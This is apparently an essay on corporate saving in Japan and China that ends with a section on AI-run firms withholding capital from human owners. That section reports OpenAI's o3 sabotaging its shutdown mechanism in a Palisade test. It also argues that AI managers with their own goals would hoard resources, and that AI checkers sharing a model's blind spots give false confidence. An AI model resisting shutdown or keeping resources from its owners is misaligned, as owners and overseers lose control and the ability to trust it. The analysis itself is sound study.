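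Profits have kept growing. Jiji Press' *Japanese Firms’ April-June Ordinary Profits Hit Record High* (2026) reports 44.7 trillion yen for the quarter, 24.6 percent more than a year earlier. Companies' time deposits, which lock money up for a fixed period, reached 77 trillion yen in March 2026, about 25 trillion more than two years before, according to 吳's *日本企業存款暴增25兆日圓 「現金為王」恐成經濟成長隱憂* (2026). Higher interest rates had given companies a reason to move money out of accounts that paid almost nothing, so the increase does not mean that they had 25 trillion yen more cash.

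How large Japanese companies' cash holdings look depends on the measure. *Real Effects of Corporate Cash Holdings* (Hattori, Fujitani and colleagues, 2023) quotes a newspaper's estimate that cash equals about 17 percent of the stock market value of large Japanese companies, compared with 5 percent for American ones. But it also cites a finding that the median Japanese firm's cash is only 4 percentage points higher as a share of its assets. Low share prices explain part of the difference. For example, 15 in cash is 20 percent of market value at a firm that investors value at 75, but 5 percent at one they value at 300.

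### From repaying debt to building up cash

Japanese land and share prices collapsed in the early 1990s, which left many companies with large debts and collateral that had lost much of its value. They used their saving to repay the debts. *Drivers of Corporate Cash Holdings in Japan* (Kim, Lopez Murphy and Xu, 2023) found that corporate debt fell from a peak of 45 percent of total assets to about 30 percent. The ratio levelled off around 2004, and companies then began to accumulate cash and other liquid assets.

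Several large banks failed in the late 1990s, and even sound companies struggled to borrow. Directors who had lived through this had good reason to want their companies to hold cash reserves.

Companies also had few reasons to expand at home, where demand was weak and the working-age population was shrinking. Kim and colleagues note that profits rose while investment stagnated. Aoyagi and Ganelli report in *Unstash the cash! Corporate governance reform in Japan* that real wages fell for most of the two decades before 2014, although labour productivity grew. Low pay helped each company's profits but left households with less to spend on what other companies produced.

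Shareholders had little power to object. A large Japanese company traditionally had a main bank, which lent it money and owned some of its shares. Kato, Li and Skinner (2017), in *Is Japan Really a “Buy”?*, explain that this system originally helped to monitor managers but later protected them, because outside shareholders could hardly replace managers who performed badly. A lender's interests also differ from a shareholder's, because a lender gains nothing extra when a borrower's risky project succeeds, and its loan is safer when the borrower has plenty of cash.

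Bank power seems to explain the high cash holdings of the past better than the later increase. According to Hattori and colleagues, Pinkowitz and Williamson linked large cash holdings around 1980 to the banks' monopoly power, and another study found that after the mid-1980s, borrowing from banks no longer affected how much cash firms held.

Cross-shareholdings also protected managers. Companies and their suppliers, customers and lenders bought shares in one another, and each normally voted with the other's management. Suppose ten companies each have 60 percent of their shares held by the other nine and 40 percent by households. All the profit ultimately belongs to households, the only outside owners, but they have just 40 percent of the votes at each company. The boards of the other nine have the remaining 60 percent, so if the boards support one another, the managers control all ten companies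 without owning any of them.

Independent directors held only 9 percent of board seats at listed Japanese companies in 2013, compared with 30 percent in South Korea, 50 percent in Britain and 70 percent in the United States, according to figures that Aoyagi and Ganelli cite. Most of the other directors had spent their careers at the company and owed their promotion to the president they were supposed to supervise.

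### Weak governance or caution

Two IMF studies from 2014 disagree about how much shareholders' weakness mattered. In one, Aoyagi and Ganelli followed about 3,400 Japanese firms and compared each firm's cash, as a percentage of its market value, with its Bloomberg governance score. The average firm scored 38.9 out of 100. They estimated how much its cash ratio would fall if the score rose to 49.1 (the average in other G7 countries except Germany), to 62.5 (the best in Japan) or to 100. The estimated fall ranged from about 1 to 23 percentage points, depending on the target and the statistical method.

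The upper figure deserves little weight because no Japanese firm came close to a perfect score. The Bloomberg score measures how much governance information a firm discloses, not how well shareholders can control the firm. Because the study divided cash by market value, a firm's ratio also falls when its share price rises, even if it pays out nothing. If investors pay more for firms that disclose more, those firms will appear to hold less cash.

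Sher (2014) estimated in *Cashing in for Growth* that Japanese companies had spare cash worth about 5 percent of GDP. He attributed the build-up to rising profits, uncertainty and difficulty raising outside money, and gave governance only a limited role. But he also found that companies had accumulated the cash at the expense of investment and dividends, and he recommended discouraging chief executives from also chairing the board.

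Later work supports the idea that firms hold cash because intangible assets make poor collateral, especially with Japanese banks, which still prefer real estate. Kim and colleagues compared each firm with itself over time and found that when intangible assets rose by 1 percentage point of a listed firm's capital, its cash rose by about 0.24 points of total assets. For unlisted firms, which usually have less collateral, cash rose by 0.27 points.

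The table shows how much of the increase in cash since 2004 this accounts for.

| Percentage points of total assets | Listed firms | Unlisted firms |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in cash | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| of which more intangible assets | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| of which lower taxes | 0.3 | little |
| *Unexplained by either* | *5.5* | *about 3.9* |

Almost three quarters of the rise therefore had other causes. The tax estimate is the weaker of the two. Tax rates fell for nearly all firms at about the same time, so the regression could not fully separate the effect of the tax cuts from the effects of other changes in those years. Still, Kim and colleagues found no sign that the cuts raised investment. They conclude that firms saved most of the money and did not raise wages either.

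Hattori and colleagues tested whether the cash helped in a crisis by comparing firms in the same industry after 2008. Firms that entered the crisis with cash one standard deviation above their industry's average expanded their fixed assets by about 2 percent more in the first year and 7 percent more by the fifth. Cash-rich firms also gained market share.

A British study had found such an effect only after 2008, but Hattori and colleagues found it about equally strong in Japan whether they measured it from 2001, 2003 or 2013. They suggest that the banking crisis of the 1990s had already led Japanese firms to rely on their own money.

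The cash was therefore not entirely idle, but most of it stayed in the bank. In the same study's yearly figures for listed firms, an extra 100 yen of cash was associated with only about 1 yen more spending on equipment, research and acquisitions the following year. A reserve can be useful without being spent, but by 2026 companies had less to fear from their lenders. 中塚 (2026) estimates in *企業の利上げ対応余力は相応にあり* that if borrowing rates rose by another half percentage point, the extra interest would take only about 3 percent of companies' ordinary profit.

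Weak governance alone cannot explain why companies started building up cash when they did, because boards were just as closed in the 1980s, when companies were borrowing heavily. The banking crisis fits the timing better. But governance may explain why companies kept saving long after the banks had recovered, since few shareholders could make a cautious board change its mind.

### Pressure from investors and the exchange

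Legal changes in the late 1990s and early 2000s made it easier for companies to buy back shares and to pay managers in stock options. These changes gave boards more ways to reward shareholders but did not require them to do so. Kato and colleagues still found that payouts rose after 2000, and that firms held less cash than their size, risk and other characteristics would have predicted from earlier behaviour. The difference was 3 to 4 percent of assets. The median firm's actual cash holdings rose, from 13 percent of assets in the early 1990s to about 15 percent in 2011.

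The government began a more deliberate campaign in 2014 with the Stewardship Code, which worked through investors. Fund managers and insurers that sign it promise to monitor the companies they invest in and to explain how they vote. By August 2014 about 127 institutions had signed, according to Aoyagi and Ganelli. Signing is voluntary, but an insurer that used to support every management proposal as a courtesy to a client now had to justify its votes if it signed.

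The Corporate Governance Code followed in 2015 and applied to the companies themselves. It asked them to appoint at least two independent directors and to explain why they held shares in their business partners. A company could refuse if it publicly explained why ("comply or explain"). A 2021 revision asked the largest companies to fill at least a third of their board seats with independent directors, and nearly all of them now do.

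In March 2023 the Tokyo Stock Exchange asked companies in its two main markets to work out their cost of capital, assess whether they earned more than that, and publish plans to improve. About half of the companies in the top market, Prime, had a price-to-book ratio below 1, meaning investors valued them at less than the shareholders' funds on their balance sheets. From January 2024 the exchange published a list of the companies that had responded. It did not fine the others, but anyone could use the list to see which companies had not responded.

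Paying out cash can raise or lower a company's ratio of market value to book value, and it helps most where shareholders trust managers least. Suppose a company has a book value of 100 and a market value of 80, and it pays out 20. If investors had valued that cash in full, the market value falls to 60 and the ratio drops from 0.80 to 0.75. If they had valued it at only half, because they expected managers to leave it idle, the market value falls to 70 and the ratio rises to about 0.88.

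The latest revision of the governance code, in July 2026, targeted idle cash, but companies got the wording softened. A February draft quoted in Jiji Press' *EXCLUSIVE: Japan Governance Code Aims to Spur Growth Investment* said that boards "should constantly check whether cash and deposits are effectively used for investment". Companies feared that activist shareholders would use this sentence against them and asked for "cash and deposits" to be removed, according to 吳 (2026) in *日本公司治理規範將改版 企業面臨「物有所值」股東挑戰*. The final version kept the phrase, but only as one example in a list of resources that also includes real estate and other assets.

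Under the new code, boards should also favour research and acquisitions over short-term payouts such as buybacks, according to Jiji Press' *企業統治指針、５年ぶり改訂＝成長投資後押し*. Earlier reforms gave shareholders more power, but Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi has complained that companies focus too much on them. A board can now cite the code when refusing a buyback, but it still has to say what it will do with the money instead. Some investors were disappointed that the code does not explicitly require companies to show that they are using their cash well.

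### More payouts and more cash

Japanese companies announced record buybacks of more than 16 trillion yen in 2024, up from about 10 trillion in 2023. The share of Prime companies with a price-to-book ratio below 1 fell from about half in 2022 to a little over two fifths in 2024. The exchange's request probably contributed to both changes, but profits were also growing, the yen was weak and share prices were rising around the world. The request went to every company in the two markets at once, so there is no obvious comparison group.

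Companies' cash holdings grew during the decade in which the reforms took effect. Bloomberg data reported in elbalad.news' *هيئة الرقابة المالية اليابانية تضغط على الشركات لتوجيه السيولة إلى الاستثمار* show that about 1,215 listed non-financial companies had 130 trillion yen in cash and deposits at the end of 2025, about 59 trillion yen (84 percent) more than ten years earlier.

Payouts and cash can rise together when profits grow. Suppose the example firm's net profit doubles from 16 to 32 and it raises its dividend from 10 to 22. Shareholders receive 69 percent of the profit instead of 63 percent, but the firm also keeps 10 a year instead of 6.

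Investment has risen more slowly than profits. In July to September 2026, it rose 5.4 percent from a year earlier, while ordinary profits rose 12 percent, according to Kajimoto's *法人企業統計、7─9月設備投資5.4％増 ＡＩ需要で7期連続プラス*. The record amounts also partly reflect higher prices. SCBRI, the research institute of Shinkin Central Bank, reports that business investment grew only modestly in real terms in fiscal 2025, and attributes this to supply shortages rather than a lack of interest in investing.

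Workers have gained even less. Companies agreed to large pay rises in the spring of 2025, but SCBRI found that employees' total income did not grow in real terms until late in the fiscal year.

### Is the money really idle?

Business groups object that companies have already invested much of what they retained, often abroad, and the data support this. Japan's net direct investment in other countries was 32.8 trillion yen in 2025, according to 전 in *日 사상 최대 경상수지 흑자에도…"회귀효과는 실종" 지적*. That is about three fifths of what non-financial companies invested in plant, equipment and software at home in fiscal 2024. Overseas subsidiaries kept 11.3 trillion yen of their profits that year instead of sending them to Japan.

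The ministry's survey covers each company separately from its subsidiaries. When a Japanese carmaker uses retained profit to build a factory in Ohio through an American subsidiary, its own balance sheet still shows that profit as retained earnings, matched by shares in the subsidiary. Any profit the subsidiary then keeps is not included in the 637 trillion yen.

This answers the accusation that companies are hoarding 637 trillion yen, but it doesn't explain the 300 trillion they hold in cash. It also doesn't show that the money reaches Japanese households, since the factory in Ohio employs American workers and the carmaker may keep the profits it earns there.

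Higher payouts would not necessarily help workers either. If the example firm paid out the 6 it keeps each year, its wage bill would still be 60. Foreign investors own about a third of listed Japanese shares by value, so if the firm's ownership were typical, roughly 2 of the 6 would leave the country. Japanese households would receive some of the rest through pension funds and insurers, but households with few savings would get very little.

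Before the 2017 election, the Party of Hope, a new opposition party, suggested taxing large companies' retained earnings instead of raising the consumption tax. Critics replied that this would tax the same profit twice, because retained earnings are what is left after corporate tax. Companies paid 22 trillion yen in corporate tax on their fiscal 2025 income, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Corporate Income Hits Record 118 T. Yen in FY 2025*.

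The critics are right about the double taxation, but governments also tax dividends after companies have paid tax on the profit. A tax on each year's retained profit would make its treatment more like that of dividends. At a rate of 10 percent, it would cost the example firm 0.6 a year, which the firm could avoid by paying a larger dividend.

A tax on accumulated retained earnings would be much harder to defend. The example firm, which had retained earnings of 120 but no cash after twenty years, would owe 12 at a rate of 10 percent. It would have to borrow that amount, which equals two years of its net saving. A tax on cash would spare such a firm, but others could avoid it by buying securities or land. It would also fall on the reserves that helped firms invest after 2008.

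### Owners who could not collect

In 2000 some Japanese companies were so cheap that a buyer could in principle have profited by closing them down. Kato and colleagues cite a count of 779 non-financial companies on the Tokyo exchange, of which about 13 percent had a market value below their cash and securities minus their debt. Suppose a company has 100 in cash and securities, 20 of debt and a market value of 70. Someone who bought all the shares for 70 and used the company's cash and securities to repay the debt would have 80 left, more than the purchase price, and would still own the business.

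But a bidder needs shareholders willing to sell. Banks and business partners held their shares to maintain a relationship and had little interest in a quick profit, so the discount could last for years. The remaining shareholders legally owned their part of the cash but had no practical way to get it.

By 2026 activist investors regarded Japanese companies as easy targets. Risk-management specialist Susumu Akiyama, quoted by 吳, says that when managers try to buy out the other shareholders too cheaply, companies now raise the price at the slightest complaint. Shareholders could already elect directors in 2000, but since then friendly companies and banks have sold many of their shares, and boards have had to justify themselves to outsiders. Companies still hold far more cash than they did before the campaign began, so shareholders have been better able to claim part of new profits than to recover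 old ones.

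## China: enterprise saving and the profits of state-owned firms

Chinese companies keep a large part of their profits, as Japanese companies do, but they invest all of it and borrow more. The table shows each sector's net lending in 2024, from the People's Bank of China's *Flow of Funds Statement, 2024 (Financial Accounts)* (2025).

| Sector | Net lending (trillions of yuan) |
|---|---|
| Households | 22.9 |
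| Financial institutions | 1.9 |
| Non-financial companies | −10.6 |
| Government | −11.3 |
| Rest of the world | −2.9 |

The companies' borrowing came to about 8 percent of China's GDP, so they were not leaving their profits idle. The dispute in China is about who benefits from those profits. The state owns many of the largest companies on behalf of the public, but for more than a decade it let most of them keep everything they earned after tax.

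### How much Chinese companies save

Corporate saving in China doubled from 11.7 percent of GDP in 1992 to 23.5 percent in 2004, then fell to 18.8 percent in 2007. *The Chinese Corporate Savings Puzzle* (Bayoumi, Tong and Wei, 2012) reports these figures from the official flow-of-funds accounts. The increase from 1992 to 2004 was more than twice the worldwide rise since 1980.

Liu, Song and Zhou, in *National saving and macroeconomic imbalances in China*, report that household saving stayed at about 20 percent of GDP between 1992 and 2007, and that government saving was around 5 percent for much of that time. They put corporate saving in 2007 at 23 percent of GDP, about 4 points higher than Bayoumi's figure. The whole country saved about half of GDP that year, so companies supplied either 38 or 46 percent of the total, depending on which figure is right. In 2009 China's statistics office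 made a similarly large revision, raising its estimate of corporate saving in 2003 from 13 to 18 percent of GDP. Bayoumi and colleagues complain that outsiders cannot check the data.

Corporate saving began to moderate after the 2008 financial crisis because exports grew more slowly while wages and land prices rose, according to Liu and colleagues. National saving fell from a peak of 50.1 percent of GDP in 2010 to 43.4 percent in 2024 (CEIC's *China Gross Savings Rate*). Companies probably caused only part of that fall, since the government also saved less.

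Household saving fell worldwide as corporate saving rose, but it did not fall in China, where household and government consumption together dropped to about 50 percent of GDP before the financial crisis. Household consumption alone was still only 39 percent of GDP in 2023, compared with an average of 59 percent in OECD countries, according to the American think tank CSIS (2025).

This makes China a much better example of output that companies kept and households did not consume than the global figures are. GDP grew so quickly that total consumption rose even as its share of GDP fell, so the falling share does not mean that Chinese households became poorer.

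### The case against state-owned firms

Many economists blamed state-owned firms for China's high corporate saving. *How Will China's Saving-Investment Balance Evolve?* (Kuijs, 2006) argued that Chinese households save a lot by OECD standards, but that much of the difference between China and other countries comes from unusually high saving by enterprises and government. According to Bayoumi and colleagues, Kuijs thought corporate saving was high mainly because state-owned firms paid low dividends, since their managers controlled money that belonged to someone else. The economist Xu Gao also traces China's high saving to a disconnect between companies and households, which stops income from flowing from investors to consumers.

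State firms had plenty of profit to keep. Liu and colleagues explain that reforms in the 1990s made them more competitive, while migration from the countryside provided cheap labour. State-owned banks lent to them at low interest rates, they could buy land at artificially low prices, and price controls kept their energy costs down. The IMF adds that many faced little domestic competition.

Some of this profit may have come from households. Suppose a state firm owes a bank 100 and pays 3 percent interest instead of the 6 percent it would pay in a free market. Its saving is 3 higher each year. If the bank makes up for the cheap loan by paying its depositors 3 less, household income is 3 lower, and the firm has gained at the depositors' expense without any cut in wages or dividends.

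### A test with listed companies

The claim about dividends was widely repeated, but Bayoumi and colleagues found no study that had formally compared state firms with private ones. They collected the accounts of 1,557 listed Chinese companies and 29,330 listed companies in 51 other countries for 2002–2007. They defined gross saving as net income plus depreciation minus dividends, and divided it by total assets rather than by profits, which can be zero or negative.

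The table shows the figures for the median non-financial company. (Medians need not add up, and the study rounds them to whole percentages.)

| Percent of total assets | Chinese, state-owned | Chinese, other | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit before depreciation | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Dividends | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gross saving | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Investment | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Gross saving minus investment | −1 | −1 | 0 |

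Chinese companies invested more than companies elsewhere, but the typical Chinese company did not save more, and state ownership made no difference to median saving. In 2007, 56 percent of the state-owned companies paid a cash dividend, compared with 45 percent of the other Chinese companies and 49 percent of companies in the rest of the world.

The economists then used a regression to compare companies of similar size in the same industry and year:

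> Saving ÷ assets = effect of size + effect of industry + effect of year + difference for China + remainder

On this measure, Chinese companies saved 7 percentage points of assets more than others, but the difference was not statistically significant. The estimate is compatible with anything from 3 points less to almost 18 points more. Since the median company saves about 5 percent of its assets, a test this imprecise could easily miss a large difference. The sample includes many small companies whose losses exceeded their assets, which is why average saving outside China was −18 percent of assets. When the economists allowed the difference to change over time, it was about 10 points and statistically significant near the start of the period.

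Bayoumi and colleagues recognise that an insignificant result does not prove there was no difference, so they also estimated a separate level of corporate saving for each country. China was near the middle of the 21 countries with the most data, below India, Australia and Britain. Those three countries were all borrowing from abroad at the time, so high corporate saving does not by itself give a country a surplus.

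The comparison within China is more precise. State-owned companies saved 0.3 percentage points more of their assets than private ones, with a margin of error of about 2 points. They may have saved a little more at the beginning of the period, but the gap soon closed.

This is good evidence that listed state companies were not unusually reluctant to pay dividends. It is weaker evidence about state ownership in general, because the study counts a company as state-owned if the state is its largest shareholder. Such a company may have thousands of private shareholders who expect a dividend, while a company that the state owns outright has no private shareholders.

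### Why the two kinds of data disagree

Listed companies made only 36 percent of Chinese enterprise profits in 2008, so the national figures depend mostly on companies outside the study. Bayoumi and colleagues reply that most unlisted companies are private, and that any unusual saving by them would be hard to attribute to state ownership. But the unlisted companies include the state-owned parents of many listed ones, and dividends paid to those parents stay in the corporate sector.

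Suppose the example firm from the first section is a listed Chinese company, and an unlisted state-owned group holds 70 percent of its shares. The firm makes a net profit of 16 and pays a dividend of 10, of which the group receives 7. The group has to pay the government 10 percent of its share of the profit, or about 1.1.

| Where the profit goes | Amount |
|---|---|
| Kept by the listed company | 6.0 |
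| Kept by its state-owned parent | 5.9 |
| Paid to other shareholders | 3.0 |
| Paid to the government | 1.1 |
| *Net profit* | *16.0* |

The listed company has paid out 63 percent of its profit, but the two companies together have kept 74 percent. Bayoumi and colleagues note that they could not trace dividends from state-owned subsidiaries to their parents, so both sides of the dispute could be right about the companies they looked at.

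The study also divides saving by assets rather than by GDP, which can hide an increase relative to GDP. If companies always save 5 percent of their assets, and their assets grow from twice GDP to four times GDP, corporate saving rises from 10 to 20 percent of GDP while the study's ratio stays at 5 percent. The regression gives a small manufacturer the same weight as a national oil company, although the oil company may count for more in the national accounts than a thousand small manufacturers.

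Timing also explains some of the disagreement. The company data begin in 2002, after much of the rise in corporate saving had already happened. In the revised national figures, corporate saving was 18 percent of GDP in 2003 and 18.8 percent in 2007, despite the peak in between. A flat trend in the company data over roughly the same years is therefore unsurprising.

Even the national figures do not clearly support Kuijs. Bayoumi and colleagues point out that in most years Chinese corporate saving was below Japan's by about 5 percent of GDP and below South Korea's by 10 percent of GDP, while Chinese household saving was often 10 percent of GDP above the average of the other six countries they compared. Companies can therefore be among China's largest savers without being the reason it saves more than other countries.

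### Private firms that could not borrow

Private companies may have had a stronger reason to save than state-owned ones. *Growing Like China* (2011), by Song, Storesletten and Zilibotti, models an economy with two kinds of firm. Private firms are more productive, but banks will not lend to them, so their owners have to fund growth from profits. The less productive state firms survive because they can borrow cheaply.

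A private firm in this position gains a lot from keeping its profit. If it has capital of 100, earns 20 percent a year and reinvests everything, its capital grows to about 620 in ten years. If it pays out half its profit, its capital reaches only about 260. A state firm, by contrast, can pay a dividend and borrow to expand.

Private firms save more of their value added than state firms do. As private firms grow and hire workers away from state firms, their share of output rises, which raises the corporate sector's average saving rate even if no firm changes its behaviour.

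The model also explains how a fast-growing country could lend to the rest of the world. The shrinking state firms need fewer loans, and the growing private firms cannot get them, so the banks invest part of households' deposits abroad.

Liu and colleagues likewise report that private firms relied on their own saving because state-owned banks favoured state firms. The alternative was to borrow from informal lenders at much higher interest rates.

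Bayoumi and colleagues looked for signs of this among listed companies. They first worked out which industries depend most on outside money, using American companies because these find it easiest to raise:

> Dependence on outside money = (capital spending − cash flow) ÷ capital spending

An industry's score is the share of equipment spending that the typical American company in it does not cover with money from its own business. If the company spends 100 and generates 60, the score is 0.4. If a lack of credit made private Chinese companies save, those in high-scoring industries should have saved more than state companies in the same industries, but they did not. However, the companies tested were listed and had already found a way to raise money by selling shares, so the result is weak evidence about the unlisted firms that the model describes.

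The two explanations have very different consequences for households. An entrepreneur who reinvests her profit owns a larger business, and can later sell it or start to pay herself more, whereas the profit a state firm keeps makes no particular person richer.

### What state firms have to pay

A 1994 tax reform let most wholly state-owned enterprises keep their after-tax profits. This arrangement was meant to be temporary. Many of these firms were losing money at the time, and they also paid for their workers' housing, health care and pensions. By the mid-2000s the surviving firms had shed much of this burden and were making large profits, but they still paid the government no dividend.

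In 2007 the central government resumed collecting a share of profits from companies under its direct control. Those in industries such as oil, electricity, telecommunications and tobacco had to hand over 10 percent of their profit after tax, and most others 5 percent. Military suppliers and research institutes paid nothing at first.

In 2013 the Communist Party leadership set a target for state-owned firms to pay 30 percent of their profits to the government by 2020, and promised to spend more of the money on people's livelihoods. The finance ministry raised the rates by 5 percentage points the following year, to between 10 and 20 percent for most companies and 25 percent for the tobacco monopoly. A company that paid 30 percent would still keep 70 percent of its profit.

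The government tried a different approach in 2017, when it ordered state firms to transfer 10 percent of the state's shares to social security funds. This gave future pensioners a claim on the firms but did not require the firms to pay larger dividends. If a firm earns 100 and pays a dividend of 20, a fund with a tenth of the shares receives 2. The fund may keep that money for years as a reserve against later pension shortfalls.

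### Dividends that do not reach households

Dividends from state firms go into a separate budget for state capital, not directly into the general budget, which pays for services such as schools and hospitals. In the years after 2007, the government returned most of this money to state firms, as new capital or to help pay for restructuring, and moved only a small part to the general budget.

The table shows how an extra dividend of 10 from a state firm to the government changes the national accounts, depending on how the government uses the money.

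| | New capital for state firms | Building a railway | Higher pensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate saving | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Government saving | +10 | +10 | 0 |
| Household income | 0 | 0 | +10 |

Corporate saving falls by 10 in every column, but households receive the money only in the last. In the first, state firms pay the money to the government, which then returns it to them. Statisticians record the return payment as a purchase of shares, so it does not raise the firms' saving, even though the firms have as much money as before the dividend. National saving does not change. A country could therefore raise its state firms' dividends and report lower corporate saving while leaving every household's income unchanged.

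Households can benefit in ways that the table leaves out. If the government spends the 10 on free medical treatment, households are better off even though their recorded income stays the same. A railway may make getting to work cheaper. State firms can also charge less for electricity, which lowers their profit instead of raising their dividend.

Officials make all of these choices. A Chinese household cannot sell its part of a state-owned group or vote on the group's dividend, whereas a Japanese shareholder who thinks a company holds too much cash can at least sell her shares.

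The Chinese government also spends slightly more of the money it receives on investment than on consumption. Lu Feng (2026), in *我国公共部门资源规模与用途估测*, estimates that the public sector had resources equal to 48 percent of GDP in 2023. About 25.5 percentage points went into investment to develop technology, industry and productive capacity, and 22.5 supported consumption by households and government. The estimate covers far more than dividends, so it cannot be used to trace a particular firm's payment. Lu argues that this emphasis on production once helped China catch up with richer countries but now contributes to weak consumption.

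## How firms run by AI could keep capital from human owners

If AI systems in practice decide a firm's investment, spending and payouts, its shareholders could end up much like the Chinese households that own state firms in name. The shareholders might remain the legal owners while the firm's capital grew and little of it ever reached them.

This worry is part of a broader argument called gradual disempowerment, which does not require an AI system to seize power or break the law. Companies hand decisions to AI because it is cheaper and faster, and their competitors have to do the same. A company today needs people as workers, managers and customers, which gives people some influence over it. If AI systems do the work and trade mostly with one another, that influence weakens, even if each system does roughly what its company asked.

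This can happen without people becoming poorer. Suppose an economy has a GDP of 100, and people decide how to use 90 of it. Decades later GDP is 1,000, and people decide how to use 300. They have more than three times as much as before, but AI systems now direct the other 70 percent of output.

Proponents of the argument have suggested measuring how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, how much they spend without supervision, and what share of GDP is due to AI, but they do not list corporate saving as a measure.

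An AI-run firm could keep capital from human owners in four ways:

- People own the shares, but the AI management always reinvests the profit.
- People own the shares, but they cannot judge the management's plans well enough to overrule them.
- No person owns the firm.
- The AI management spends the firm's money on its own ends before any profit appears.

### Directors decide the dividend

In Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, the board decides whether to pay a dividend, and shareholders cannot force one by vote. German shareholders vote on how much profit to distribute, but managers can usually put up to half of the year's profit into reserves first.

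Judges rarely overrule a board that prefers to reinvest. The best-known exception is *Dodge v. Ford Motor Company*, which the Michigan Supreme Court decided in 1919. Henry Ford, who held 58 percent of the shares, had stopped the company's large special dividends although it had more than $50 million in cash. He wanted to cut car prices and build a new plant, and he thought the shareholders had already made enough. The Dodge brothers, who owned 10 percent, sued. The court ordered the company to pay shareholders about $19.3 million, but it let Ford build the plant because judges "are not business experts".

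Ford lost largely because he had openly put other aims ahead of his shareholders' profit. If he had said that the plant would earn them more in the long run, he might well have won. An AI system could give a reason like that every year, and the reason might be true.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that Delaware law requires directors to be natural persons. An AI system therefore cannot sit on a Delaware board, and human directors would have to keep approving its plans. They would risk little by doing so, since the law generally protects directors who rely in good faith on expert advice, although it is unclear whether an AI system's advice would qualify.

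Shareholders who want a dividend can elect different directors, unless a founder or a group of allied companies holds most of the votes. But shareholders may be content to go without dividends for decades if the firm reinvests well and pays out later.

An AI manager with goals of its own would have a reason never to start paying out profits to shareholders. Arbel and colleagues argue that AI agents need resources, above all computing power, whatever their goals. A manager that wanted only to enrich shareholders would start paying out cash once it ran short of good projects, but one with other goals would prefer to keep it, much like human managers who hoard cash.

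Competition could also favour firms that never pay out. Suppose such firms start with 1 percent of all corporate capital, the other firms pay out half their profit, and every firm earns 10 percent a year. After thirty years the firms that never pay out have about 4 percent of the capital, and after a century they have about half. But this assumes that shareholders spend their dividends. If they invest the money in new firms instead, the capital they control grows as fast as that of the firms that never pay out.

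### Human owners and an AI with the key

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", which people would own and AI systems would run. They want courts to be able to hold someone responsible when an AI agent causes harm, which is difficult when agents can copy themselves, merge and disappear. An A-corp could own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued. Its human owners would have to be listed in a public register, and a sale of the company would take effect only once it was recorded there.

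A company's owner would give an AI manager a secure digital key. Any system with this key could spend the company's assets, sign contracts for it and settle its lawsuits. It could also give other AI systems narrower permissions, such as making purchases of up to $100. A bank would check that the permission was valid without needing to know which AI system was using it.

The proposal relies on AI managers wanting to protect the company's money. If the company has to pay damages, the managers have less to spend on their goals, so they have a reason to obey the law. An owner who withdrew most of the capital would weaken this deterrent because the company would have little left to lose, so a regulator might want A-corps to retain a good part of what they earn.

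Arbel and colleagues expect badly organised A-corps to run out of money, and the survivors to pursue consistent goals that generally match those of their senior AI managers. That consistency would help courts deter wrongdoing, but it is less reassuring for an owner who wants a dividend, because the manager's goals may require it to keep the money. In that case, the owner needs a reliable way to take back the key.

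Shareholders' right to replace management is worth less if an AI manager might not cooperate, and some AI systems have resisted being switched off. In a 2025 test by Palisade Research that Arbel and colleagues describe, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. It resisted less when the researchers told it to allow "the machine", rather than "yourself", to be shut down. This is weak evidence about how an AI manager would react to dismissal, because o3 is now an old model and was not running a company.

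### Plans that owners cannot check

Owners may also leave an AI management in charge because checking its work costs too much. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model this problem mathematically in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. In their model, the cost of having AI do a task falls as computing power grows, but the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience. The gap between what AI systems can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens.

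Suppose an AI manager proposes 1,000 projects a year. A careful human review costs 5 per project, while an unreviewed project loses an average of 3 through mistakes or misuse. Reviewing everything would cost 5,000 and save at most 3,000, so sensible owners approve the projects unread. They still lose 3,000 a year and do not know which projects caused the loss.

Owners cannot check some plans in time, however much they spend. If a research programme takes fifteen years to produce results, its owners cannot learn from the outcome until most of the money is gone. Catalini and colleagues also expect people to become worse at checking, because experts learn by doing routine work early in their careers, and AI is taking over that work.

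An owner could use a second AI system to check the AI manager. Suppose the manager makes a serious mistake in 10 percent of projects, and an independent checker misses one in ten of those mistakes. Only 1 percent of projects then go ahead with a serious mistake. But if the checker uses the same model and has the same blind spots, it may miss nearly all of the mistakes. Catalini and colleagues warn that this kind of checking can create false confidence, since the owner sees that every project has passed a review.

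In these circumstances the owners' right to dismiss the management is less useful than it seems, because any replacement would be another AI system whose plans they also could not check. Large investors that hold shares in thousands of companies have little reason to study any one of them.

Owners already face a version of this problem. Few shareholders in a drug company can assess its research, yet drug companies pay dividends. Owners who cannot judge a plan can still see whether they receive cash. They could require an AI-run firm to pay out a fixed share of its profit and let it invest the rest as it liked. That would protect them as long as they could trust the profit figure.

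### Companies that no person owns

Some large companies already belong to foundations, which have no owners. The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark controls the drug maker Novo Nordisk and uses its income for purposes such as medical research. People benefit from the profits because the foundation's charter and human board direct the money to them. A foundation with a vaguer purpose and a board that always followed an AI system's advice could let the capital accumulate instead.

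American law may also allow a company with no owner. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern described how to create one from a limited liability company, whose owners are called members. A person sets up the company as its only member, with an operating agreement that requires it to do whatever a piece of software decides. The person then withdraws, leaving the software in control of a company that has legal rights, even though the software has none itself.

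This might not work, because many states dissolve a company that has had no members for a certain time, often 90 days, and the operating agreement may not be able to override that rule. In another version, two companies each become the sole member of the other. This resembles the cross-shareholdings that protected Japanese managers, except that there are no outside shareholders.

Lynn LoPucki, another legal scholar, argued in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that software could operate through ordinary legal forms, and that it would be harder to hold anyone accountable because companies are so easy to create. Officials might not notice that a company had lost its last human owner, since many states, as Arbel and colleagues note, do not require limited liability companies to disclose their owners. A public register like the one they propose for A-corps would make an ownerless company much easier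 to spot.

Software can also control money without a company, because a program that has the private key to a cryptocurrency account can spend what is in it. A court might decide that the money legally belongs to whoever launched the program, but it could not seize the money without the key.

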